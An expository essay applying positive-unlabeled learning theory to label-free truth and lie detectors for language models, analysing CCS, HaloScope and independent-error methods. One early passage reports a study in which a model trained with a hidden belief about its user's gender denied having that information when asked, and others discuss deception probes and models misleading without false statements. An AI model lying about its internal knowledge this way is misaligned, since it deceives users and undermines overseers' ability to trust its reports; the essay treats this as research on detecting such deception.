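# What positive-unlabeled learning theory implies for label-free lie and falsehood detection in language models

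## Truth detectors without labels, and the theory of learning from one labeled class

A truth detector for a language model scores the model's statements by how likely they are to be false. A lie detector instead looks for statements that go against what the model itself represents as true. The ordinary way to build either one is to train a classifier on examples marked with the right answer. A label-free detector is trained without any examples marked true or false.

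Positive-unlabeled learning, or PU learning, is the statistical study of a related problem, in which the learner has some examples known to belong to one class and a second collection that nobody has sorted. The name dates from the early 2000s. Standard applications include medical records, which list the diseases a patient has but seldom the ones the patient lacks. The theorems apply to any kind of example that meets their assumptions, including a language model's statements, but most of the difficulty lies in whether those statements meet them.

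### Why labels are scarce

*Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025) treats the lack of labeled data as central to the problem of detecting hallucinations, since annotators must check large numbers of outputs and keep doing so to maintain quality. Some claims are too hard for annotators to check at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, warn that a model trained on human ratings may learn to write false text whose errors the raters cannot detect. Unlabeled text, however, accumulates freely whenever people use a deployed model, as Du, Xiao and Li (2024) observe in *HaloScope*.

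Lies pose a further problem because the text alone does not show whether a statement is a lie. A falsehood is a statement that is not true, while a lie is a statement the model makes even though its own internal information contradicts it. If a model whose training data end in 2024 names as prime minister someone who left office in 2025, the statement is a falsehood but not a lie, because the model has no internal information to the contrary. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model at the UK AI Security Institute to hold a hidden conviction that its user is female. The model noted in its written reasoning that it knew this, and it used feminine endings when translating the user's sentence into French. When asked directly, it lied, denying that it had any information about the user's gender.

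A lie can also be true. Suppose a model wrongly believes a bridge opened in 1930 but, under pressure, gives the correct year, 1932. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, would count this as a lie if the model intended to mislead, because they define lying as a mismatch between statement and belief plus that intent. Cooney and colleagues would not, because they also require the statement to be false. The broader definition suits detectors that work from a model's internals, since they would have to detect the mismatch.

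To label a lie, someone has to establish what the model represents. Ren and colleagues ask the model about the same fact three times without pressure, add two indirect yes-or-no questions, and compare the answers with what the model claims under pressure. Their automated labels agreed with manual ones in 86.4% of 150 test cases. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) used a similar comparison, then had a second model review the candidates with full information. The review changed about a quarter of the labels.

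Some of that noise may be impossible to remove. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's model Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept to this so firmly that they think the instructions changed its belief, in which case "I am Qwen" is false but not a lie. Cooney and colleagues also point out a circularity. Showing that a model holds a belief that contradicts what it says is already a form of lie detection, so people can confidently label only the lies that some method can already detect.

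Checked truths are therefore much easier to collect than checked lies, and a theory built on them is mainly a theory about falsehoods. To apply its results to lies, we must replace "true" with "honest" throughout and also check the labeled statements against what the model believes. Even a perfect lie detector would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) draws attention to cases in which a model misleads someone without saying anything false.

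### Probes, and how to score them

Most of these detectors work on activations, the vectors of numbers a model computes internally while it reads or writes text. For a statement x, φ(x) denotes the activation vector at some chosen point, often the last word of the statement. A probe is a small classifier that takes φ(x) as input. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far along that direction φ(x) lies. Training a probe is routine with labels. Without them, how to choose the direction and which end of it to call "true" is an open question.

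Detectors are usually judged by their AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random falsehood above a random truth. For a lie detector, the comparison is between lies and honest statements. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned whole models as lie detectors and reached 0.95 on the kinds of lies they had trained on, but 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

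AUROC measures only ranking. It does not depend on how common falsehoods are, and it does not determine where to set the threshold for an alarm. The choice of threshold can affect results considerably. Cooney and colleagues re-ran a 2025 deception probe that had reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. After they corrected the code that set its threshold, it caught 73.2%.

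### PU data

Call the statements that someone has checked and found true the verified truths, and the statements nobody has checked the unlabeled pool. Let P_T be the distribution of true statements, P_F that of false ones, and P_U that of the pool. (Each may run over texts or over activation vectors; the algebra is the same.) The pool is a mixture:

P_U = αP_T + (1 − α)P_F

Here α is the class prior, the share of true statements in the pool, so 1 − α is the share of falsehoods. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) already makes this part of the connection between the two fields. It gives the same equation for a language model's output, with the share of falsehoods as the parameter.

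For example, a team might have 1,000 verified truths and 10,000 unchecked statements from a model's logs. If α is 0.8, 8,000 of the unchecked statements are true and 2,000 are false. The team can compute activations for all 11,000 statements, but it doesn't know α.

Checking statements turns up both truths and falsehoods, so a team with only verified truths usually got them from an existing source. Bekker and Davis (2020) note in their survey of the field, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, that databases of facts typically contain only true statements, and that a missing statement may be true or false. The team could make falsehoods by altering entries, but these would follow the team's idea of an error, whereas P_F is the distribution of the errors this particular model makes. If the team instead checks a random sample of the model's output and keeps the errors it finds, it is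 no longer doing PU learning and can train a classifier in the ordinary way.

Ready-made truths are not a random sample either. The propensity e(x) is the probability that a true statement x is among the verified truths. Bekker and Davis show that the verified truths follow the distribution (e(x)/c)·P_T(x), where P_T is the distribution of all truths and c is the average propensity. A truth with twice the average propensity is therefore twice as common among the verified truths as among all truths. SCAR ("selected completely at random") is the convenient assumption that every true statement has the same propensity, which makes the verified truths a random sample of all truths.

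The data can arise in two ways, and it matters which. In the two-sample setting the team draws the 1,000 truths from one source and the 10,000 statements from another, and the pool is a fair sample of what the model says. In the one-sample setting it starts with 11,000 model statements, verifies 1,000 of the true ones, and calls the remainder the pool. Verification has then removed truths from the pool and no falsehoods. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, give the correction. If π is the share of truths before anyone checked and c the fraction of truths verified, then

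α = (1 − c)π / (1 − cπ)

With π = 0.8, there are 8,800 truths among the 11,000 statements. Removing 1,000 verified truths leaves 7,800 in a pool of 10,000, so α is 0.78, only slightly below π. Verifying 5,000 truths would leave 3,800 in a pool of 6,000, lowering α to about 0.63. Wang and colleagues found that methods designed for two samples lose much of their accuracy on one-sample data unless researchers correct for this shift, and that published comparisons had mostly overlooked it.

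### Levels of supervision

In *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier*, Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018) asked when a learner can estimate a classifier's error rate without bias. They ranked types of training data by level of supervision, with PU data between the extremes. Each type amounts to one or two sets of statements with given shares of truths.

| What the team has | Share of truths in each set | Can it estimate a detector's error rate? |
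|---|---|---|
| One unlabeled pool | α | No, even if it knows α |
| Two unlabeled pools | θ and θ′, different | Yes, if it knows the shares |
| Verified truths and a pool | 1 and α | Yes, if it knows α and SCAR holds |
| Labels of both classes | 1 and 0 | Yes |

The "no" in the top row is a theorem, and the proof is short for a plain count of errors. Suppose we could assign a fixed penalty a to each statement a detector marks false, and b to each one it marks true, so that the average penalty over the pool always equaled the detector's error rate. A detector that marks everything false is wrong about every truth, so a must be α. One that marks everything true is wrong about every falsehood, so b must be 1 − α. A perfect detector marks a share 1 − α false and a share α true, so its average penalty would be 2α(1 − α). That is 0.32 in the running example, but a perfect detector's error rate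 is zero, so no such penalties exist. We can use the pool to count how many statements a detector marks true, but not to check whether they are the right ones.

With a second pool that has a different share of truths, the team has two equations in two unknowns, P_T and P_F, and can solve them. Lu and colleagues tested this method on images of handwritten digits. Their classifier's error rate was 2.3% with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and 4.2% with shares of 0.7 and 0.3. Getting the shares wrong by a fifth barely changed either error rate. *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (2025) applies the method to text.

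For a language model, one pool might be its answers to easy questions and the other its answers to obscure questions. I expect problems, because the method assumes that truths look alike in both pools, and a classifier could tell these pools apart by learning to recognize obscure subjects.

Verified truths do the work of a pool whose share is known to be 1. Solving the mixture equation for the part the team cannot see gives

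P_F = (P_U − αP_T) / (1 − α)

Suppose a probe passes as true 900 of the 1,000 verified truths and 7,400 of the 10,000 statements in the pool. If α is 0.8 and SCAR holds, the 8,000 truths in the pool account for about 7,200 of those passes. The other 200 must be falsehoods, out of 2,000, so the team can estimate that the probe catches 90% of the falsehoods even though the team has not identified any of them. If α were 0.7, the same counts would mean that 1,100 of 3,000 falsehoods got through, or 37%. The estimate therefore depends on α, which the team can determine from the data only under some further condition. The best-known condition is irreducibility, which requires that the distribution of falsehoods not contain the distribution of truths as a component. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) lists it among the standard conditions.

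The same algebra works with the classes swapped. A team that has caught a few of a model's lies can treat them as the labeled class and everything else the model said as the unlabeled pool. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) describes this situation for online reviews, where investigators can sometimes prove that a review is deceptive but the rest stay unlabeled. *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection as Positive Unlabelled Learning* (2020) lists deceptive reviews among the tasks where PU methods have already helped. With language models, SCAR would be the assumption most likely to fail, since the lies people catch are likely to be the clumsy ones.

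Strictly label-free detectors use less supervision than any of the methods above. HaloScope starts from a single pool of raw model output. CCS (contrast-consistent search), the method of Burns and colleagues, has slightly more information because it trains on contrast pairs, in which the same question is answered once "yes" and once "no", so exactly one version is true. Its training objective still doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true". Swapping the sides of a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gives an AUROC of 0.1, and an unlabeled pool alone can't distinguish the two. For a probe that separates the classes this well, a dozen representative verified truths would usually be enough to identify the "true" side, because most of them would fall on it.

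## What unlabeled statements alone can determine

A team with no verified truths has only the unlabeled pool. With enough statements, it can estimate the pool's distribution, P_U, as precisely as it likes. But P_U doesn't determine the distributions the team wants, P_T for true statements and P_F for false ones, because many different pairs can be mixed to give the same P_U.

### One pool, many splits

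Suppose the team sorts 10,000 statements into four bins by their activations, with 4,000 in A, 3,000 in B, 2,000 in C and 1,000 in D. Real activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, but finer bins would not change the argument. The table gives four ways the true statements could be distributed across the bins, with the rest false.

| Possible split | True in A | True in B | True in C | True in D | α |
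|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehoods mostly in C and D | 4,000 | 2,800 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.8 |
| Classes that overlap heavily | 2,500 | 1,500 | 700 | 300 | 0.5 |
| Same mix in every bin | 2,400 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 600 | 0.6 |
| Top row with the names exchanged | 0 | 200 | 1,000 | 800 | 0.2 |

All four rows fit the data perfectly. In fact we can pick any share of truths r(x) for each bin x, without regard to the other bins, and set

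α = Σ r(x)P_U(x), P_T(x) = r(x)P_U(x)/α, P_F(x) = (1 − r(x))P_U(x)/(1 − α)

Every way of splitting the bins into truths and falsehoods gives the same pool. Counting only whole statements, there are 4,001 × 3,001 × 2,001 × 1,001 such splits, or about 24 trillion. A larger pool would let us estimate the sizes of the bins more precisely, but not the share of truths in any of them.

This matters when the team evaluates a detector. If the top row is right, a detector that flags everything in C and D catches 1,800 of 2,000 falsehoods and wrongly flags 1,200 of 8,000 truths. If the classes overlap heavily, it catches only 2,000 of 5,000 falsehoods. If the bottom row is right, it flags 90% of the truths and 15% of the falsehoods, so the team would do better to reverse it.

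Irreducibility doesn't help here, because the same pool fits both the top row, where it holds (bin A contains truths and no falsehoods), and the row with heavy overlap, where it fails. Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026) point out in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* that, in general, nobody can directly verify irreducibility from unlabeled mixtures, because it concerns an unobserved component and share.

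### Which side is true

The bottom row of the table remains a problem even for a team that has found the right split. Replacing α with 1 − α and exchanging P_T with P_F gives the same P_U in the mixture equation, so no calculation on the pool can determine which group contains the true statements. A single outside fact can settle this. For instance, a team that knows most of the model's statements are true can rule out the bottom row, although this is risky when the questions are hard and α may be close to 0.5.

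Burns and colleagues suggest a way to identify the truths without labels. Suppose a probe has sorted statements into truths and falsehoods, but we don't know which group is which. If we join one statement from each group with "and", the result is false because one of its parts is false, so the group the probe assigns it to must be the falsehoods. Joining them with "or" would give a truth. The method works because "and" doesn't treat truth and falsehood symmetrically. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout its truth table gives the table for "or".

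This test depends on the model representing the truth of compound statements in the same way as that of simple ones. It also assumes that the two groups are truths and falsehoods. The statements that a logically consistent fictional character accepts and rejects would pass the same test. In their experiments, Burns and colleagues instead computed the accuracy with each group taken as the true one and reported the higher figure. With 400 test questions, a probe that guessed at random would score about 52% on average under that rule.

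### Two pools with different shares

Lu and colleagues prove that the impossibility holds for any bounded penalty that is lower for a very confident right answer than for a very confident wrong one, not just for a count of errors. They assume that truths and falsehoods never overlap, which should be the easiest case for a classifier, so the impossibility does not arise from some statements being hard to classify.

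A team normally makes choices around training, such as which layer of the model to read, by comparing error rates on held-out data, but a single unlabeled pool doesn't provide error rates. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested label-free probes on Meta's Llama models and read the layer at which CCS performed best on a set of math problems, a choice that required the correct answers.

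With two pools, whose shares of truths are θ and θ′ and whose distributions are P and P′, the situation changes:

P = θP_T + (1 − θ)P_F

P′ = θ′P_T + (1 − θ′)P_F

If each class has the same distribution in both pools, the solution is

P_T = [(1 − θ′)P − (1 − θ)P′] / (θ − θ′)

P_F = [θP′ − θ′P] / (θ − θ′)

Suppose 90% of one pool and 40% of the other are true, and a detector flags 17% of the statements in the first and 52% in the second. The team can then calculate both of the detector's error rates without checking any individual statement. It flags (0.6 × 0.17 − 0.1 × 0.52)/0.5, or 10%, of the truths. It flags (0.9 × 0.52 − 0.4 × 0.17)/0.5, or 80%, of the falsehoods, so it misses 20% of them.

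But the counts do not determine the shares, which have to come from elsewhere. If the team had believed the shares were 0.8 and 0.3, the same counts would have given 3% and 73%, which look just as plausible. Lu and colleagues therefore treat the shares as given, and *Mitigating Overfitting in Supervised Classification from Two Unlabeled Datasets* (2019) repeats that unlabeled data cannot reveal them without further assumptions. To estimate the overall error rate, the team also needs the share of truths in the data where it will use the detector.

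To train a classifier that ranks statements from most to least likely to be true, the team only needs to know which pool contains more truths, because the ratio P(x)/P′(x) rises with P_T(x)/P_F(x) whenever θ is greater than θ′. This probably explains why Lu and colleagues could enter the wrong shares and still train nearly the same classifier.

The two shares must also differ substantially. Both solutions divide by θ − θ′, and the error bound that Lu and colleagues prove is inversely proportional to that difference. With shares of 0.52 and 0.48, the estimated share of truths that a detector flags is 13 times its flag rate in the first pool minus 12 times its flag rate in the second. A sampling error of one percentage point in the first pool's flag rate therefore moves the estimate by 13 points.

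### Contrast pairs as two pools

A set of contrast pairs contains two pools of this kind, one with all the "yes" versions and one with all the "no" versions. If the correct answer is "yes" for a share p of the questions, then a share p of the "yes" pool and a share 1 − p of the "no" pool are true, so θ − θ′ is 2p − 1. Lu and colleagues do not discuss language models and Burns and colleagues do not use the two-pool theorem, so what follows is an inference from combining their work.

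There is an obstacle at the start, because the theorem requires truths to look alike in both pools and here they end in different words. Let μ_T and μ_F be the mean activations of truths and falsehoods apart from any effect of that last word, and let w_yes and w_no be the shifts that the words "yes" and "no" add. Then

mean of the "yes" pool = pμ_T + (1 − p)μ_F + w_yes

mean of the "no" pool = (1 − p)μ_T + pμ_F + w_no

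difference = (2p − 1)(μ_T − μ_F) + (w_yes − w_no)

Every question appears once in each pool, so their subject matter cancels out. At p = 0.5 the truth term also cancels out, leaving only the effect of the wording.

Suppose a statement's being true raises an activation by 2, and the answer "yes" raises it by 5 compared with "no". If the correct answer is "yes" for 80% of the questions, the mean activation is 0.6 × 2 + 5 = 6.2 higher after "yes" than after "no". At 50%, the difference is 5 and comes entirely from the wording. A team that saw only the 6.2 couldn't tell how much of it came from truth and how much from wording. A second set of questions, of which only 20% have the correct answer "yes", would give a difference of 3.8. Subtracting one difference from the other cancels the wording effect, and (6.2 − 3.8)/1.2 gives the truth effect of 2. But the team would again have to know the share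 of questions with the answer "yes" in each set, and the wording effect would have to be the same in both.

The effects of truth and wording on an activation may not be additive. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, replicated a finding that models encode truth and polarity (whether a sentence affirms or denies something) in a shared subspace. Truth might therefore shift an activation further after "yes" than after "no". The formula still holds if μ_T − μ_F is the average of the two shifts, because the extra part is the same in both members of a pair and cancels when we subtract one from the other.

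Burns and colleagues remove the wording effect in a simpler way. Before training, they subtract from each activation vector the mean of its own pool. Both means are then zero, and so is their difference, whatever the value of p. This removes the wording effect, but it removes the (2p − 1)(μ_T − μ_F) term too. Here is the example with p = 0.8:

| Statement | Activation before centering | After centering |
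|---|---|---|
| True, ends in "yes" | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| False, ends in "yes" | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| True, ends in "no" | −1.5 | 1.6 |
| False, ends in "no" | −3.5 | −0.4 |

The truths are now at 0.4 in one pool and 1.6 in the other, so the two-pool theorem still doesn't apply. They would coincide only at p = 0.5, where the shares are equal and the theorem is no help. The centered pools then have the same distribution along this activation, so any signal must come from the pairing.

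The pairing does carry a signal. Subtracting the centered activation of the "no" version from that of the "yes" version gives 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8 for questions with the answer "yes" and −1.6 − 1.6 = −3.2 for questions with the answer "no". The two groups are 4 apart at any p, which is twice the truth effect. But the team still has a single unlabeled pool, now of questions, that it wants to split by answer. Anything else that makes the two versions differ more for some questions than for others will also split the pool.

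The share of the variation in this pool that comes from truth depends on p. In the example, the variance due to the answers is 16p(1 − p), which is 4 when the answers are balanced, as they were in the experiments of Burns and colleagues, 0.16 when 99% are "yes", and zero when all of them are. When failures are rare, the data are unbalanced. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on sequences of computer commands of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe. Label-free methods did poorly on the balanced set, partly because features such as length stood out more than safety, and they often did worse on the unbalanced ones.

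### The CCS loss and what minimizes it

CCS looks for a probe whose outputs behave like probabilities of truth. Let s(x) be the probe's output for a statement, between 0 and 1, and let x⁺ and x⁻ be the "yes" and "no" versions of a question. The loss for that question is

[s(x⁺) + s(x⁻) − 1]² + min{s(x⁺), s(x⁻)}²

and training minimizes its average over all the questions. The left-hand term, the consistency term, penalizes outputs that don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by always giving 0.5, so the confidence term on the right requires one of the outputs to be close to 0. With outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. To answer the question, CCS averages s(x⁺) and 1 − s(x⁻), which here gives 0.85, and says "yes" if the average is above 0.5.

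Burns and colleagues justify the method by arguing that truth has a consistency that few other features in a language model are likely to share. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss itself does not support this claim.

A probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Such a probe outputs h for the "yes" version and 1 − h for the "no" version. The two outputs always add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero, and one of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too. The loss is a sum of squares, so it cannot go below zero. The probe's answer is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h, so in this example it answers "yes" exactly when the question has an even number of letters.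 With 600 training questions there are 2⁶⁰⁰ such features, and each one gives a probe with the optimal loss.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, and another theorem in the same paper covers this case. It uses a symmetric version of the loss, in which the confidence term is the smallest of s(x⁺), s(x⁻), 1 − s(x⁺) and 1 − s(x⁻). Given any trained probe and any set of target answers, we can construct a second probe. It keeps the first probe's outputs on questions where the first probe's answer already matches the target, and replaces each output s with 1 − s on the others.

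- The consistency term becomes [(1 − s(x⁺)) + (1 − s(x⁻)) − 1]², which is [1 − s(x⁺) − s(x⁻)]², the same as before.
- The confidence term doesn't change either, because the four numbers have only traded places.
- The averaged prediction becomes 1 minus its old value, so the answer flips.

The new probe gives the answers we wanted and has exactly the same loss on every question as the old one. Under the original loss, flipping the outputs can change the loss. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.1 and 0.8 give 0.02. This difference arises only because the original confidence term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, regardless of which answer is right. Farquhar and colleagues regard this asymmetry as a quirk of the formula.

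The paper acknowledges that its theorems prove only that such probes exist. Training may not find them, and a linear probe may not be able to express them. However, a linear probe can always exchange "true" and "false" for all questions at once without changing the symmetric loss, because reversing the sign of every weight and of the constant turns each output into 1 minus itself.

Other features depend on what the activations contain. A linear probe can often fit many different sets of answers to the training questions. If it reads 4,096 numbers per statement and trains on 1,000 pairs, it has more weights than statements. Unless the activation vectors are linearly dependent beyond what centering imposes, some setting of the weights will match any assignment of answers to those questions that includes both "yes" and "no", with a loss arbitrarily close to zero. Those weights may not continue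 the pattern on new questions, but a low training loss is still weak evidence that a probe has found the truth.

On new questions, a linear probe can follow a feature h only if some direction in the activations encodes the exclusive or (XOR) of "the question has h" and "the statement ends in 'no'", meaning that exactly one of the two is true. Truth in a contrast pair has the same form, as one participant points out in the discussion of the Alignment Forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, since a statement is true when either the answer is "yes" or the statement ends in "no", but not both. The post discusses evidence that models often represent XORs linearly even when the XORs have no obvious use. Participants expected these arbitrary XORs to be much less prominent in the activations than the useful ones.

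Truth is not the only feature that can satisfy the loss, and I think this is the main disagreement with Burns and colleagues. Probes could still usually find truth if it were usually the most prominent such feature in models. Only experiments can settle that, and in those of Farquhar and colleagues, probes often followed a planted word or a character's opinion instead.

The part of the loss that expresses the logic of negation also seems to have little effect by itself. Schouten and Bloem removed one term from the loss and trained probes on Llama-2-7b activations, using five datasets on which CCS does well.

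| Terms in the loss | Mean accuracy across the five datasets |
|---|---|
| Both | 87% to 100% |
| Confidence only | 81% to 100% |
| Consistency only | 60% to 70% |

They also tried to make the consistency term work by ruling out the always-0.5 solution in other ways, but this didn't help. The confidence term must therefore do more than prevent that solution, and they attribute its effect to the fact that it favors directions along which the activations vary a lot.

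### Three detectors with independent errors

A known method learns from one unlabeled pool, but it relies on the strong assumption that different detectors' errors are conditionally independent. Suppose three detectors each mark every statement as true (+1) or false (−1). Their errors are conditionally independent if, among the true statements, one detector's mistakes carry no information about the others' mistakes, and the same holds among the false ones.

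Three detectors might be enough because they give as many free numbers as there are unknowns. They can produce eight patterns of marks, whose frequencies add up to 1, so seven of the frequencies are free. The seven unknowns are the class prior α and, for each detector, the share of truths and the share of falsehoods that it marks correctly. Two detectors would give only three free numbers for five unknowns.

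Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, give a simple method for finding the solution. Let uᵢ be the share of truths that detector i marks true minus the share of falsehoods that it marks true, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. Independence implies that the covariance between two detectors' marks is

Rᵢⱼ = 4α(1 − α)uᵢuⱼ

The detectors covary only because they all respond to the truth. From three covariances we can isolate one detector:

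R₁₂R₁₃/R₂₃ = 4α(1 − α)u₁²

Suppose the covariances are R₁₂ = 0.3072, R₁₃ = 0.2048 and R₂₃ = 0.1536. Then the right-hand side is 0.4096, and its square root is 0.64. The same calculation gives 0.48 and 0.32 for the other two detectors. These values show how the detectors compare, but we can't tell how good each one is without knowing α.

To find it, Jaffe and colleagues use the average product of all three detectors' deviations from their means:

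T = −8α(1 − α)(2α − 1)u₁u₂u₃

This measures how lopsided the marks are. If truths are common, the detectors are usually slightly above their means together and occasionally far below them together, which makes T negative. In the example, T is −0.1475. Dividing by 0.64 × 0.48 × 0.32 gives −1.5, which corresponds to α = 0.8, and the three detectors then have u = 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The team can then separate the two kinds of error using how often each detector outputs "true". If the best detector outputs "true" for 79% of the statements, it must classify 95% of the truths and 85% of the falsehoods correctly.

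But a square root can also be negative. Taking −0.64, −0.48 and −0.32 gives α = 0.2 and three detectors that are all worse than guessing. This fits the marks equally well, so the name swap is still possible. Jaffe and colleagues exclude it by assuming that more than half of the detectors beat guessing. That assumption is mild for detectors trained with labels, but label-free probes have no established "true" side, so for them it assumes the information that is missing.

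Assuming that the detectors' errors are independent rules out almost all of the 24 trillion splits, because those splits would leave the errors correlated. Kanamori and colleagues show that fewer independent measurements can be enough if there are more pools. Their theorem implies that, under further conditions, two detectors with independent errors and two pools with different, unknown shares of truths are enough to recover P_T and P_F, but again not to tell which is which.

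The assumption of independent errors can be partly tested with four detectors, because each of the four possible trios yields its own estimates. In the experiments of *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020), the trios agreed when the correlations between errors were small and disagreed when they were large. The paper left open how the size of the disagreement relates to the size of the correlations. Agreement among the trios would not prove that the detectors track the truth. If four probes all follow the opinion of a character named in the text, and their errors in predicting it are independent, the trios will agree, and their estimates will accurately measure how well each probe predicts that opinion.

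Conditional independence is hard to obtain. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) gives the examples of advisers who have not communicated with each other and algorithms with different design principles or separate sources of information. Probes that read the same activations share one source of information. If the model misinterprets a question or has learned a popular misconception, the activations reflect the error, and every probe is likely to misclassify the same statement. Errors can be correlated even between probes with different training objectives. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with a probe that simply uses the direction along which the pair differences vary most. In every case they examined, the two probes agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. For reference, two independent methods that are each right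 80% of the time would agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions.

Shared errors bias the estimates, because the method treats agreement on those errors as evidence of accuracy. Suppose half the statements are true, three detectors each classify 80% of both classes correctly, and two of them are copies of each other. The copies have a covariance of 1 with each other and 0.36 with the third detector, whose errors are independent of theirs. The method then estimates that the copies are 100% accurate and the third detector is 68% accurate, although all three are equally accurate. This may be one reason why Canavan and colleagues found that combining many label-free probes improved results only occasionally.

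To detect falsehoods, a team could use detectors that draw on different sources, such as a probe, a search of reference works and a model from another company. These detectors might still make the same errors when a widespread misconception has reached all of them. Fewer detectors are suitable for lies, because a reference work contains no information about what the model being tested represents as true.

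## How label-free detectors pick a direction, and what they find

A pool of unlabeled statements can be split into true and false in trillions of ways, so training a detector on it requires an assumption about what sets truth apart. The older detectors assume that truth accounts for more of the variation in a model's activations than anything else does. Some newer ones rely on the model's own judgment of what is true.

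### From contrast pairs to a direction

Burns and colleagues tested CCS with six language models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and questions about a passage. They usually took 1,000 questions from a dataset, made both answers equally common, and trained on 60% of the questions. Training has four steps:

1. Write out each question with each of its two answers, and record the activations at the last word of both versions.
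2. Subtract from each activation vector the mean of its own pool.
3. Start from random weights and adjust them gradually to lower the average CCS loss.
4. Repeat this from ten random starts and keep the probe with the lowest loss.

Burns and colleagues use labels only after these steps, to decide from test accuracy which side of the probe means "true".

CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five of the six models. The average excludes the sixth because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2% accuracy after an adjustment that made both answers equally common, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%.

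They also tried a simpler method without the loss. It subtracts the centered activations of the "no" version from those of the "yes" version and finds the direction along which these differences vary most (the top principal component). It answers "yes" to questions on one side of zero along that direction and "no" to the rest. This method reached 70.1%, almost as high as CCS, although it doesn't use the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

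The principal-component method finds truth only if truth causes more variation than any other feature, which depends partly on the questions. In the earlier example, the two groups of questions were 4 apart, so truth contributed a variance of 16p(1 − p), where p is the share of questions whose right answer is "yes". Suppose a character in the text gives an opinion on each question, and the opinion is "yes" half the time, independently of the right answer. If the opinion moves the difference by 3 in a perpendicular direction, it contributes a variance of 2.25. When half the right answers are "yes", truth contributes 4, so the method finds it. When 90% are "yes", truth contributes only 1.44, so the method finds the character's opinion instead, even though the way the model represents both hasn't changed.

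Unbalanced answers also make the cutoff at zero unreliable. If 99% of the answers are "yes", centering puts the "yes" group at 0.04 and the "no" group at −3.96. Even a little noise would then push nearly half of the "yes" group below zero. The AUROC wouldn't show this, because it measures only ranking.

### HaloScope

HaloScope, the method of Du and colleagues, doesn't need contrast pairs. It starts from a model's ordinary answers to questions:

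1. Record the activations at the last word of each answer, and subtract the mean of the whole pool.
2. Find the few directions along which the centered activations vary most. These are the top singular vectors, v₁ to v_k.
3. Score each answer by how far it lies from the center along these directions. With one direction, the score is the squared projection (φ(x)·v₁)². With several, it is an average of the squared projections that gives more weight to the directions with more variation.
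4. Treat answers that score above a threshold as false and the rest as true.
5. Train a small neural network to separate the two groups, and use it as the detector.

The score depends on Du and colleagues' assumption that most answers are true and that a small or moderate share are falsehoods, which lie farther from the center. This assumption also determines which answers count as false, since squaring removes the sign of the direction and leaves only the distance from the center.

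To see how much the share of falsehoods matters, suppose all truths lie at one point along some direction and all falsehoods lie 10 units away. Centering puts the truths 10(1 − α) units from zero and the falsehoods 10α units from zero.

| Share of falsehoods | Score of a truth | Score of a falsehood | Variance due to truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 98.01 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
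| 60% | 36 | 16 | 24 |

When 50% of the statements are false, the score can't distinguish the classes, and at 60% it gives truths higher scores than falsehoods. Rare falsehoods would score very high along the right direction, but they add so little variance that the top direction will probably reflect something else. In this simple model, falsehoods therefore have to be rare enough to lie far from the center and common enough to determine the direction. Real falsehoods might also score higher because they are more scattered than truths, in which case their share would matter less.

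More features could determine the top direction in HaloScope than in the principal-component method. The principal-component method subtracts one member of a contrast pair from the other, which removes most of the effect of the subject matter. HaloScope works on single answers, so a pool with a few questions about chemistry might yield a chemistry detector.

Du and colleagues still reported good results in 2024. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, HaloScope reached an AUROC of 0.786 with a small Llama 2 model, compared with 0.810 for a classifier trained with labels on the full pool. CCS reached 0.613, or 0.680 when they trained it on the model's own answers. The gap between HaloScope and the labeled classifier is hard to interpret because a different random split of the same questions lowered HaloScope's result to 0.764.

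Du and colleagues also used labels. They set aside 100 question-and-answer pairs to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. Comparing settings by how well they detect falsehoods requires knowing which of the 100 answers are true. The choice of layer mattered a lot. When they summed the scores from all layers instead, the AUROC fell to 0.658. Labels could even compensate for a wrong assumption about the share of falsehoods, by leading the researchers to pick a layer where falsehoods happen to lie farther out.

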